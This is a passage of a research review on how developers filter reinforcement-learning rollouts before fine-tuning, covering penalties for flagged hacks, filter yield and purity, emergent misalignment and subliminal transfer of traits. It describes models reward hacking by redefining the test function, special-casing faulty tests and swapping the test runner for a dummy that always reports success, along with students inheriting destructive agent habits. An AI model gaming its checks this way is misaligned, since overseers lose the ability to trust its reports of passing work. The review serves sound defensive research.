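### Dropping or penalising flagged rollouts

During reinforcement learning, developers can drop a flagged rollout from the update or keep it and lower its reward. Khalifa and colleagues lowered the reward for hacks when training Qwen2.5-7B, which they had first fine-tuned on the data that contained hacks. An honest success earned 1, a failure 0 and a hack $1-p$, with $p$ set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Hacking fell below 20%, larger penalties worked better, and the model kept improving at the puzzles. On HumanEval, the share of cheats fell from 38% to 15% as the penalty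 increased.

Telling the model not to edit the test also reduced hacking, but it was a poor substitute because the model solved no puzzles under the stricter of two prompts and only about 40% under the milder one.

The penalty needs only a simple diff to detect hacks, because every hack in this environment changes either the test or the puzzle's numbers and target, all of which the model should leave alone. However, the diff has to run on every rollout. Filtering the SFT data requires more information, since it involves checking the true answer, but it only has to be done once.

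Another group of researchers compared dropping hacked rollouts with penalising them. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on LeetCode problems and told the model the name of the function that would run the tests. The model could replace that function by defining its own with the same name. It almost never did so at first, but the exploit had become dominant after 80 to 100 steps. By the end of training, the model hacked 79% of the time.

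With a perfect detector, penalising flagged rollouts kept hacking at about zero and dropping them kept it at 0.9%, both with no loss of coding ability. With less accurate detectors, penalising prevented hacking more reliably than dropping did but harmed coding ability more. Across all detectors, hacking rose above 20% in four runs that dropped rollouts and in one that penalised them. With a judge model as the detector, two of the three runs that dropped rollouts ended in hacking. Each setting had only three runs, and results varied widely between them.

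Dropping flagged rollouts can fail when the detector flags too many. If it removes half of a batch, including many legitimate rollouts, the few hacks it misses have more influence on the update.

Penalties fail when they are too small for the detector's error rate. In these runs a correct answer earned 3 points and the right format another 0.5. A penalty of 3 points therefore left a detected hack with 0.5, the same as an honest failure. If the detector misses a share $m$ of the hacks, a hack earns on average

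$$3.5-3(1-m).$$

With $m=0.1$ this is 0.8, so hacking still scores higher than failing. To remove the advantage, the penalty has to exceed $3/(1-m)$, about 3.3 points here. The weak penalty in Jiang's experiments was ineffective for a similar reason.

Hacking rose slightly when the researchers dropped flagged rollouts, even with the perfect detector. Their definition of a hack covered only solutions that failed the real tests. If a model wrote a correct solution and also replaced the test function, the rollout stayed in the training data and reinforced this behavior.

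Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is especially vulnerable to this problem because it can only drop rollouts. In the runs with no remedy, 79% of the final model's responses were hacks and another 14% were correct solutions that also replaced the test function, so at most 7% were correct without tampering. If developers had kept only the responses that passed the real tests, at least two-thirds of their corpus would have contained the exploit. To remove it, they would also have had to reject correct solutions that tampered with the tests.

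## What filtering costs

Every filter rejects some rollouts that developers would want to keep. Suppose a policy produces 10,000 rollouts on a fairly easy task and gets 4,000 of them right, 3,000 by grounded work and 1,000 by luck or exploits. An outcome filter alone has a yield of 40% and a purity of 75%. Now add a process filter that passes 90% of the grounded rollouts and 20% of the ungrounded ones. It keeps 2,700 grounded rollouts and 200 ungrounded ones. This raises purity to 93%, but it lowers yield to 29% and discards 300 grounded rollouts.

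On a hard task, the same policy might get only 100 of 10,000 rollouts right, 60 of them ungrounded. The same process filter then keeps 48 rollouts, 36 grounded and 12 ungrounded, for a purity of 75%. The easy task reached that purity after one filter, while the hard task needs both.

The reason is that a process filter multiplies the odds of groundedness by a fixed factor. If $P$ is the purity before the filter, $P'$ the purity after it, and $g$ and $u$ the pass rates of grounded and ungrounded rollouts, then

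$$\frac{P'}{1-P'}=\frac{P}{1-P}\cdot\frac{g}{u}.$$

Here $g/u$ is 4.5, so filtering raises the odds from 3:1 to 13.5:1 on the easy task and from 2:3 to 3:1 on the hard one. A second process filter of the same quality would bring the hard task to 93% as well, with about 35 rollouts left, if the two filters made unrelated mistakes. That is unlikely if both are judge models reading the same text.

Developers can also make one filter stricter. The pass rates in this table are invented, but they have a typical shape.

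| Threshold | Grounded that pass | Ungrounded that pass | Easy task: kept | Easy task: purity | Hard task: kept | Hard task: purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No process filter | 100% | 100% | 4,000 | 75% | 100 | 40% |
| Lenient | 98% | 50% | 3,440 | 85% | 69 | 57% |
| Medium | 90% | 20% | 2,900 | 93% | 48 | 75% |
| Strict | 60% | 5% | 1,850 | 97% | 27 | 89% |
| Very strict | 30% | 2% | 920 | 98% | 13 | 91% |

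On the easy task, going from medium to strict filtering removes 900 grounded rollouts and 150 ungrounded ones, or six grounded rollouts for each ungrounded one. The next step removes thirty for each ungrounded one. On the hard task, going from medium to strict removes 12 grounded rollouts and 9 ungrounded ones, a much better ratio, but leaves only 27 examples. LongVT's overlap threshold of 0.3 is one point on a similar trade-off curve.

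Outcome filters also discard good rollouts. Chaudhry, who compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, at first required the answer on a line in one exact format. Among 49,600 outputs, this rule marked 3,326 correct answers as wrong because of details such as bold type. Of the 2,843 problems it labelled as hard, the model had answered 678 correctly in a format the rule rejected. Tests that reject valid fixes, like those in SWE-Gym, also remove good rollouts from coding data.

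### The tilt toward easy tasks and familiar methods

If developers sample both tasks equally, the outcome filter keeps 40 easy rollouts for every hard one. The process filter raises that to 60, because a larger share of the hard successes than of the easy ones were ungrounded.

Chaudhry's data show how far filtering can tilt a training set toward easier prompts. One set had 33 easy, 33 medium and 34 hard prompts, classified by how often the base model solved them. The model attempted each prompt 192 times. Of the 7,961 rollouts left after removing wrong answers and duplicates, only 595 came from hard prompts. That is about 18 for each hard prompt and 112 for each of the others. Five prompts had no correct rollouts, so they dropped out of the set.

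GRPO corrects for this tilt toward easier prompts. Suppose a policy solves one prompt in seven of eight attempts and another in one of eight. Each success on the first prompt gets an advantage of 0.38, and the single success on the second gets 2.65, so the successes on each prompt have the same total weight. SFT on the successful attempts gives the first prompt seven times the weight of the second.

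Filtering also favours methods that the policy already uses well. Suppose the policy tries a new method in 10% of its attempts and succeeds 40% of the time, while its usual method succeeds 80% of the time. The new method makes up 5% of the kept rollouts. If each new policy copies the mix of methods in its training data, that share falls to 1.4% after three rounds, even if the new method would have become better with practice. A process filter can strengthen this bias when its grader gives low scores to valid but unusual steps.

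The simplest remedy is to limit the number of rollouts kept per prompt. Reflection AI kept at most three per task. Chaudhry suggests that a limit might narrow the gap with GRPO but did not test one. A limit also makes the corpus less pure, because it raises the share of rollouts from hard prompts, where successes are less trustworthy. Taking 48 rollouts from each of the two tasks above would give a purity of 84%, compared with 93% for all the rollouts that passed both filters.

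### GRPO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the same prompts

Chaudhry tested whether rejection-sampling fine-tuning can match GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, when both methods use the same prompts and the same verifier. A program generated the problems. One problem asks the model to take the integers from 3 to 51 that are even and divisible by 8, square them, reverse the digits of each square and report the median, which is 652. For each set of prompts, Chaudhry used the best of nine settings for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, but a single published recipe for GRPO.

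| Training prompts | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9% | 74.3% |
| 100 of mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| 73 that the base model sometimes solved | 66.9% | 77.8% |

The base model scored 67.3% on the same test, so rejection-sampling fine-tuning barely changed its accuracy. On the 73 selected prompts, GRPO led by 10.9 points. These were the prompts in the mixed set that the base model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, which are the ones GRPO can learn from. Chaudhry had predicted that choosing them would recover most of GRPO's advantage, but it recovered none.

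Most of GRPO's gain came on hard problems. On the 100 hardest test problems, the base model scored 29%, the models trained on filtered rollouts 23% to 30%, and the GRPO models 41% to 58%. One would expect a corpus dominated by easy prompts to fall short on these problems.

Chaudhry then repeated the sampling and fine-tuning for three rounds, each time sampling from the latest model. This recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points, though that figure is uncertain because testing the same model on a different machine changed its score by up to 2.3 points. The remaining 7.7 points could come from several differences in GRPO, which learned from failures, sampled from a fresh policy 300 times instead of three, and used a higher learning rate and more rollouts.

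Chaudhry's experiment tested one small model on one synthetic task, with three runs per setting, so its numbers may not carry over to other tasks. It also used at most 100 prompts and, except in the three-round version, sampled rollouts only once. Xiong's team found a much smaller gap between filtered training and GRPO, using about 860,000 problems and sampling from the current policy at every step. Much of the gap Chaudhry measured may therefore come from reusing a small, stale set of rollouts.

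GRPO's advantage was also in reliability. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved 98% of the first 100 test problems, and the GRPO models solved about 96%. The base model already had the skill, but training on its filtered rollouts did not make it use that skill consistently.

### Choosing among correct rollouts

When several rollouts for a prompt pass the filters, developers must choose which to use. In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026) saved all the rollouts from the GRPO training of several teacher models and used them to train students with 1.2 to 4 billion parameters. They compared this with the usual practice of sampling new solutions from the finished teacher.

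Students trained on a random correct rollout for each problem scored 1.95 points lower in mathematics and 4.44 lower in coding than students trained on new solutions. One reason is that the saved rollouts come from every stage of the teacher's training, including early stages when it wrote poorly. On a coding task to remove duplicates from a list, one passing rollout took 6,945 tokens and another from the same group took 114. The longer one contained a correct function followed by thousands of tokens of unrelated text, including code for Android permissions. The verifier ran only the block of Python code, so it treated the two as equal, but SFT trains on every token.

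As a remedy, the researchers chose the rollout with the highest average log-probability per token under the teacher, a value GRPO had already computed. With the same prompts, this beat random choice by an average of 1.5 points on MATH-500, although it helped in only six of nine comparisons.

The rule can also favor rollouts that repeat themselves. Once a model starts repeating a word, each repetition is almost certain, so the average log-probability goes up. In one group, the rule chose a correct program followed by the word "assistant" repeated up to the 8,192-token limit. Across 3,252 coding tasks, it picked 34 rollouts that hit the length limit, compared with 14 for random choice. Tiwari and colleagues recommend adding a simple check for length or repetition.

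They also found that, for nearly every student, SFT on 519 easy mathematics problems, which the teacher had always solved, matched or beat SFT on random rollouts from 10,897 problems. These students were learning from a different model, which may explain the apparent conflict with Chaudhry's result. Most of the 519 solutions came from the second half of the teacher's training, so they probably showed its improved way of reasoning, which a student can pick up from easy problems. A model trained on its own easy successes has much less to learn from them. The smaller set also had an advantage because students made six passes over it, compared with two over the larger set.

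### Imitating only the good turns

A long rollout can contain one bad turn and many good ones. Instead of discarding it, developers can leave the bad turn in the context but exclude it from the loss, a technique called masking. If a rollout has $K$ turns, and $m_k$ is 1 for a turn the model should imitate and 0 otherwise, SFT maximises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} m_k\,\log\pi_\theta(\text{turn }k\mid\text{everything before turn }k).$$

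The mistake stays in the context when the model is trained on the next turn, so the model can learn to recover from it without learning to make it.

In *Searching Videos as Trees*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to recover from wrong moves. The agent searches a long video by moving through a tree of segments. It can zoom in on part of a segment, zoom out, shift to a neighbouring segment or answer. The researchers generated demonstrations in which the agent deliberately enters the wrong segment and then finds its way back. They masked the wrong moves and trained on the recoveries. The final agent, which was also trained with reinforcement learning, backtracked in roughly 60% of its test rollouts.

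Liu and colleagues used a simpler mask in their video model, training only on the last two turns of each demonstration, where the model picks the correct span and then answers. Without the mask, the model's mean IoU on ReXTime fell from 29.5% to 18.8% and its accuracy from 74.4% to 70.6%. On VideoMMMU, accuracy fell from 53.2% to 47.9%. These losses are larger than those from removing the overlap reward, which suggests that imitating false starts substantially hurts performance.

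Masking is especially useful when the grader makes mistakes. If a grader wrongly rejects 5% of good turns, a faultless rollout of 20 turns has only a 36% chance of passing a filter that requires every turn to pass. With masking, developers would keep 95% of its turns on average.

But developers have to know which turns to mask. In the tree search, they knew because they had planted the mistakes. Liu and colleagues assumed that later turns are better, which they acknowledge will not hold for all data. In ordinary rollouts, a grader has to find the bad turns, and any it misses go into the training data. Masking also leaves little worth training on in a rollout whose answer came from a leak, since the rest of the work may not have contributed to the result.

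### Learning from failed attempts

Deng and colleagues kept some of the failures that rejection-sampling fine-tuning throws away. For each problem, they sampled 16 solutions and joined a few wrong ones to a correct one, with short remarks in between that mark the change of approach. If a share $r$ of the samples is wrong, with $u$ different wrong answers among them, the number of failures they include is

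$$k=\min\big(k_{\max},\,\lfloor \alpha\,r\,u\rfloor\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant and the brackets mean rounding down. With $\alpha=1$, a problem with half its samples wrong and four different wrong answers contributes two failures. A problem with no failures contributes an ordinary correct solution.

This table gives the average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Problems | Correct solutions only | With failures |
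|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 15,000 | 27.9% | 34.0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 100,000 | 38.8% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 15,000 | 45.8% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 100,000 | 50.2% | 52.3% |

The failures helped most when data was scarce, and varied failures helped more than repetitive ones. With the same number of failures per problem, LLaMA3-8B scored 43.2% on the MATH benchmark when the wrong answers differed and 40.7% when they repeated the most common error. Allowing up to four failures per problem was better than allowing one, but allowing six brought no further gain. Some of the improvement may come from training on more text per problem.

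Deng's team compute the loss over the whole sequence, so the model also learns to write the wrong attempts, which masking is meant to prevent. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) avoids this in 90% of its examples by making the failed attempt part of the input, so the model learns to write only the reflection and the corrected solution. Deng's team also drop every problem with no correct sample, so the hardest problems are still missing.

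Another option is to train on pairs of correct and incorrect rollouts with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Tiwari and colleagues found this unreliable on its own. With random pairs, the student Gemma-2-2B scored 7.2% on MATH-500, compared with 18.6% after SFT on random correct rollouts. They got steadier results from a short round of SFT on the easiest problems followed by DPO on the rest. On average, students trained this way scored within a point of those trained on new solutions from the finished teacher, without any new sampling.

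STaR filled in the hardest problems by showing a model the correct answer and asking for reasoning that leads to it. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this approach with the same model, problems and correctness filter in both conditions. Training on the reasoning written toward a known answer sharply lowered accuracy. The instruction to reach the answer caused the damage, rather than the answer being visible. A correctness filter cannot detect this damage because all the final answers are right.

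### When filtering by correctness does not help

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,000 experiments on building SFT data for reasoning. Each compared versions of one pipeline step by generating 31,600 examples and fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. DeepSeek-R1 wrote most of the solutions. The team tried many ways to remove bad answers, including checks by a language model and majority votes, but none improved the results significantly. Sampling up to 16 answers per question helped because it made the dataset much larger.

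The datasets in these experiments were the same size, so having less data does not explain the first result. Training on wrong answers from a strong teacher apparently did little harm. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) supports this. It directly compares models trained on correct and incorrect reasoning, and concludes that neither correctness nor the variety of prompts is the main limit on this kind of training. A long solution by a strong model may contain many sound steps and useful habits, such as checking intermediate results, even if its final answer is wrong.

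Guha's team got better results by taking questions from the one or two best sources than by mixing 8 or 16, so more variety in the questions was not always an advantage. Selecting questions by difficulty also helped. Filtering the questions can therefore help even when filtering the answers does not.

These findings concern students learning from a stronger model, and mostly errors that have little in common. A rough calculation shows why that matters. Suppose each grounded rollout pushes the model's parameters in the same useful direction, and every rollout also adds some random noise. With $G$ grounded rollouts among $N$ kept ones, the useful push grows with $G$ and the noise with $\sqrt{N}$. The ratio $G/\sqrt{N}$ for the thresholds in the first table is then:

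| Threshold | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| No process filter | 47 | 4.0 |
| Medium | 50 | 5.2 |
| Strict | 42 | 4.6 |

On the easy task, the medium filter hardly helps, and the strict one is worse than no filter. But both filters help on the hard task, where most of the correct rollouts were ungrounded.

The calculation fails if the ungrounded rollouts share a shortcut. They then also push the model in a consistent direction, and adding more data of the same purity strengthens that push as fast as the useful one. This fits the coding experiments, where training data with 1.2% hacks was enough to teach several models to cheat, and SFT on random correct rollouts made a model depend more on a leaked answer. Developers therefore have to remove repeatable exploits, even though more data can make up for scattered mistakes.

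Comparing filtered and unfiltered sets of equal size can also overstate a filter's benefit. In *ClawTrack*, training on 5,000 filtered rollouts beat training on 5,000 random correct ones, but a developer with a larger set of correct rollouts could train on all of them. The equal-size result applies when rollouts are plentiful and training time is limited.

A filter that helps on average can still hurt in some cases. *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) reports an overall gain from removing training examples whose reasoning gave away the supplied diagnosis. But filtering lowered accuracy from 77% to 50% on 74 cases where the model trained without the filter had used the same kind of giveaway phrase with the right diagnosis. Selecting cases by that model's successes inflates its accuracy on them, so the true drop is probably smaller.

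### The price of each check

Generating rollouts is often the step that uses the most compute. Tiwari and colleagues cite an estimate that it used 87% of the energy needed to post-train one 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. In their own mathematics experiment, they avoided generating 58.3 million tokens by reusing saved rollouts.

The cost of the checks themselves varies widely.

| Check | Work for each rollout | Reported cost or benefit |
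|---|---|---|
| Probability under the teacher | None, if GRPO saved it | 1.5 points better than random choice on MATH-500 |
| Probability under the student | One pass of the student over the text | About 1 more point on MATH-500, none in coding |
| GRIFT | A forward and a backward pass | 3.6 times faster with adapters in five layers than in all |
| TRACE | 25 short answers, with five cuts and five samples each | – |
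| Judge model | At least one reading of the whole rollout | Under 20% more training time in *FAPO* |
| Annotated time window | A simple calculation | A person or strong model must label each task |

Developers pay for an annotation only once per task, unlike the other checks. If an annotation costs a dollar and a judge call costs two cents, the annotation is cheaper once developers check more than 50 rollouts of the same task. Liu and colleagues list the cost of verified annotations as a limitation of their method.

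Rejection-sampling fine-tuning does not always take less GPU time than reinforcement learning. In Chaudhry's experiment on the 73 selected prompts, the final SFT run took 5.9 GPU-hours and GRPO took 25.1. But the search for good SFT settings took another 18.5 hours, and the SFT figures leave out the time spent sampling rollouts, which GRPO's figure includes. On the easy prompts, where the filter kept 13,834 rollouts, the final SFT run alone took 21.3 hours, compared with 15.5 for GRPO.

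Running the low-compute answer check first also reduces the number of rollouts a judge has to read, to only 100 of 10,000 on the hard task. With this order, each grounded rollout in the final corpus takes about 278 attempts but fewer than three judge calls, compared with about four attempts and one or two judge calls on the easy task. Developers can therefore use a judge that needs much more compute on hard tasks, where replacing a wrongly rejected rollout also takes the most attempts.

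## What a model can still learn from filtered data

Even if a filter removes every hack, a model trained on the remaining rollouts may still hack. It may have had the tendency before training, or it may learn it from the honest rollouts.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* includes a test of the first possibility. The researchers collected coding rollouts written by frontier models, and a judge model classified about half of them as hacks. They removed all the hacks and fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the rest. On 99 new tasks with exploitable grading, the model hacked less than about 5% of the time. When the prompt told it to subvert the task, it hacked about 30% of the time, the same as before training. Training on the filtered data therefore gave the model no new tendency to hack, but did not remove its existing one. Each result comes from one training run.

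### Honest answers that increased hacking

In 2025, another group of researchers found a case where training on honest answers made a model hack more. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with a few visible test cases, one of which was wrong. The model could pass every test only by special-casing, which means writing code that returns the wrong expected output for that one input. The experiment had three steps:

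1. Sample ten answers per problem with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) that tells the model to pass the tests even if it has to special-case. Under this prompt, 28% of answers were hacks.
2. Keep only honest answers.
3. Delete the system prompt from the kept examples and fine-tune the same model on them.

The fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. Hacking fell when the researchers left the system prompt in the training examples.

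The reasoning left in the filtered data may explain this. A judge model found that 50% of it mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that a test was wrong. In one example, the task was to return the smallest of three numbers, and a test expected 20 as the minimum of 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a condition to work around the error, then wrote correct code. The filter kept this answer because the code did not exploit the faulty test, so SFT also trained the model on the reasoning.

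Deleting a prompt after sampling and then training on the responses is a known way to make the prompt's effect permanent, because the model learns to respond as if the prompt were still there. STaR does something similar when it deletes the hint from its backward reasoning. The result shows that filtering responses by their answers can leave much of a prompt's influence in the data, though the researchers do not think this explains why frontier models hack today.

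#### Models in which hacking fell

The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with. In every model, deleting the system prompt still led to more hacking than keeping it.

The same data can raise one model's hacking rate and lower another's. Suppose that after training on the data, a model considers hacking in 50% of its attempts and goes through with it in 20% of those, for a hacking rate of 10%. If it considered hacking in 10% of attempts before training and went through with it in half of those, its rate doubles from 5% to 10%. If it considered hacking in 90% of attempts and went through with it in 80% of those, its rate falls from 72% to 10%.

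#### Objections to the experiment

The training set had only 146 examples, and the judge model that screened them could have missed some hacks. Two missed hacks would make up 1.4% of the data, slightly more than the share that led to widespread hacking in Countdown-Code, although the hacking there also required further reinforcement learning. The researchers read many of the examples and removed two or three hacks the judge had missed. They had also seen the same effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and no judge was needed.

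Another objection is that the filter may favour problems that rarely lead to hacks. A model trained on them would see talk of passing tests, but not situations where it had to resist a hack. Sampling ten answers per problem reduces this bias, because even a problem that often leads to hacks will usually produce at least one honest answer.

The researchers also reported that training on the honest answers produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks alone. This comparison is misleading because the examples in the ordinary training still contained the system prompt, so a model can learn from them to hack when told to without hacking more by default. When the system prompt was deleted from both sets, training on the hacks increased hacking more.

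Training on the answers without the reasoning would be one useful test. If hacking still increased, the visible reasoning could not be the only cause.

### Whether hacking leads to wider misalignment

A policy that learns to hack during reinforcement learning may change in other ways too, and its rollouts could carry those changes as well as a tendency to hack. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to hack in the company's own training environments also misbehaved on unrelated tests. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many other kinds.

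Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. The coding environment had three exploits. The researchers described the exploits to some models in the prompt and asked them not to use them. They first trained other models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the exploits.

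All the prompted models learned to hack under most settings, but misalignment was inconsistent. The most misaligned prompted models had average misalignment rates of 4% to 6% across six tests. Among the models trained on documents, only the Olmo models learned to hack, and their rates averaged 6% to 13%. Almost 11 of the 13 points in the highest average came from one test, in which the model framed a colleague 65% of the time.

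Training on the documents about hacking increased misalignment in two of the four models, even before reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid's team had not found this effect. If the effect is real, text about hacking can change a model's behaviour without giving it any hacks to imitate.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov left out the documents and let Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B discover exploits. Both models came to hack frequently. One exploit replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. The models also hacked more in some unfamiliar environments, but they showed essentially no new misalignment on MacDiarmid's six tests. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a collection of tricks instead of a general disposition, though they say longer or better-tuned training might have given a different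 result.

The same two models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on insecure code with SFT. Re-training on rollouts also uses SFT, so if many hacks get through the filter, a policy that learned only to hack during reinforcement learning could produce data with worse effects on the next model. This is only a possibility, because the insecure code came from a different dataset and not from the hacking policies.

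### Subliminal learning

Hack-related reasoning is visible, so a stricter filter could remove it. But a model can also acquire a trait from outputs unrelated to that trait, which is called subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues, who discovered it in 2025, told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on the numbers chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student started from the same model.

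In the GPT-4o-mini experiment, the effect persisted when other models trained on the same answers. An entirely subliminal effect should have disappeared, so the visible reasoning probably matters. But the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which had written the answers, so subliminal learning may have added to it.

#### Why a shared starting model matters

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect through steering vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activations. Adding a steering vector while the model runs changes the model's behaviour, for example by making it favour cats.

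Let $h_0(s,x)$ be the activations of the original model with system prompt $s$ and user prompt $x$, and $h_1(s,x)$ those of the student after fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues compare two average shifts:

$$v_{\text{teacher}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h_0(s_{\text{trait}},x)-h_0(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\big],$$

$$v_{\text{student}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h_1(s_{\text{neutral}},x)-h_0(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\big].$$

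The trait prompt causes a shift, $v_{\text{teacher}}$, in the teacher's activations. Fine-tuning also causes a shift in the student, which never sees the trait prompt, and this shift became closely aligned with $v_{\text{teacher}}$ during training. When the researchers removed $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the teacher's activations while it wrote the data, the student acquired almost none of the trait, even though the teacher still had its prompt.

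SFT makes the training text more probable. If that text was written by a copy of the student's starting model with shifted activations, the student can make it more probable by shifting its own activations in the same direction. A reader can't see anything about cats in the numbers, but the shift that slightly changes which digits the model chooses also changes its answers about animals. The same shift doesn't help a different model predict the text, because that model represents these things differently. In one test, steering OLMo toward a trait made it worse at predicting numbers that Qwen had written with that trait.

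Teams that re-train a policy on its own rollouts usually meet this condition. The policy was trained from an earlier checkpoint, and SFT moves that checkpoint, or the policy itself, toward the model that wrote the rollouts. Some of that movement is intended, because it carries the policy's new skill. If the policy's tendency to hack is part of the same change, a filter that reads the text may not be able to separate it from the skill.

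#### How fragile the effect is

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) argues that the effect depends on training with LoRA adapters, which GRIFT also uses. An adapter's rank sets the size of its matrices. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B named the wolf in answers about animals after training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. The rate before training was 8.9%.

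| System prompt in the test | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 22.0% |
| None | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.8% | 10.7% |

The preference peaked at a middle rank and mostly disappeared without the system prompt used in training. It also disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's weights. Blank and colleagues agree that subliminal learning occurred only in low-rank training, although they found a weaker and less consistent shift in fully fine-tuned students.

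A developer who updates all the weights during SFT therefore has less reason to worry about subliminal learning. The dependence on the prompt is less reassuring, because developers often use the same chat format and system prompt in training and deployment.

The effect extends beyond numbers to paraphrased sentences. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a teacher model with a preference for dolphins paraphrased sentences about other subjects, and a judge model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. The student's preference for dolphins was 19 percentage points higher than that of a neutral teacher's student, and 18 points higher when the sentences insulted dolphins. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 nano through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which does not disclose its training method,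 so the result is not evidence for or against the claim about LoRA.

#### Unsafe habits in agent rollouts

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) studies a case closer to filtered rollouts. The researchers used 150 tasks to train a teacher model, Llama-3.1-8B, to prefer destructive actions, such as deleting a file instead of archiving it. They trained a control teacher on the same tasks, but with reversible actions in place of the destructive ones. The destructive teacher then wrote 400 plans for 60 safe tasks, such as reading files and writing reports. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "remove" or "purge", and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest.

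| Model | Destructive action first, single turn | Destructive action first, multi-turn | Multi-turn episodes ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the control teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the destructive teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

In the multi-turn test, the agent could investigate before acting, and its actions took effect. The control student stayed close to the original model in this test, so the format of the training data explains little of the difference. But results varied greatly between training runs. In the single-turn test, the destructive teacher's three students scored 59.8%, 37.8% and 8.8%.

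The Qwen student's rate of destructive first actions rose 9 points over its own baseline, compared with 34 points for the Llama student. A shared starting model again seems to help transfer, although the Qwen runs varied as widely as the Llama runs and one ended below the baseline.

Dang and colleagues could not identify what passed the habit to the student. The student may have learned something from which tasks remained after filtering, which a check of individual plans cannot detect. In the main runs, the filter removed 39% to 84% of the destructive teacher's plans, including every plan for some tasks, but almost none of the control teacher's. Task selection cannot be the whole explanation, because the habit also passed to larger models when the filter kept most of the data.

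One result suggests that reward hacking may transfer less easily, because it requires a task with an exploit. When a teacher was trained to be destructive only after a trigger phrase, its students did not inherit the behaviour. However, the trigger had only partly worked in the teacher, so there was less behaviour to pass on.

#### Repeated rounds

Even if every round of SFT starts from the same clean checkpoint, the data can carry a trait from one round to the next. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to express a love of owls and had it generate number sequences. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers, had that copy generate more numbers, and continued this way for ten generations.

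The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer about animals. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation, then lost about a tenth of its value per generation on average, reaching 21.1% in the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. These figures average three chains, two of which the researchers chose because more of the teacher's output passed the filter, so the rate might fall faster in a typical chain. The researchers also used LoRA throughout.

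Without the usual system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their activations were still shifted in the owl direction on every test prompt. A behavioural test that uses only one system prompt can therefore miss a trait that appears under another.

### Filtering the reasoning as well

The most direct response to hack-related reasoning is to remove it. Dropping the 32% of examples in the GPT-4o-mini data that state an intention to pass the tests would also reject a lot of ordinary work, because wanting to pass the tests is normal in coding and most tests are correct. A narrower rule could reject only reasoning that considers special-casing.

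The researchers guessed that halving the share of reasoning that mentions tests would reduce the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. They therefore expected part of the effect to survive, especially in GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the data.

A model's reasoning can also leave out what it is about to do. In some of Golechha's runs, the model tried to solve the problem properly in its reasoning and then hacked anyway. Detectors that use gradients or activations may catch some of these cases, but a policy that hacks can also produce honest rollouts, which contain no hack to detect.

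Subliminal transfer is even harder to filter out. Dang and colleagues had a judge model check the plans that had passed their keyword filter for any hint of destruction. The judge removed one of the 1,200 plans, and the student models' average rate of destructive actions did not fall.

### Sampling from an earlier checkpoint

Developers can also generate the data with a checkpoint from before hacking became common, which has less of a tendency to hack to pass on. GRIFT sampled from early checkpoints, though mainly to help its detector.

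The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Dang's control students, whose teacher had no destructive habit, stayed close to the original model in the multi-turn test. Blank's students acquired almost none of the trait when its direction was missing from the teacher during data generation. Both results suggest that removing the trait from the teacher works better than filtering the data it produces. But neither study compared checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run, where a policy may start to favour exploits before it uses them often enough for anyone to notice.

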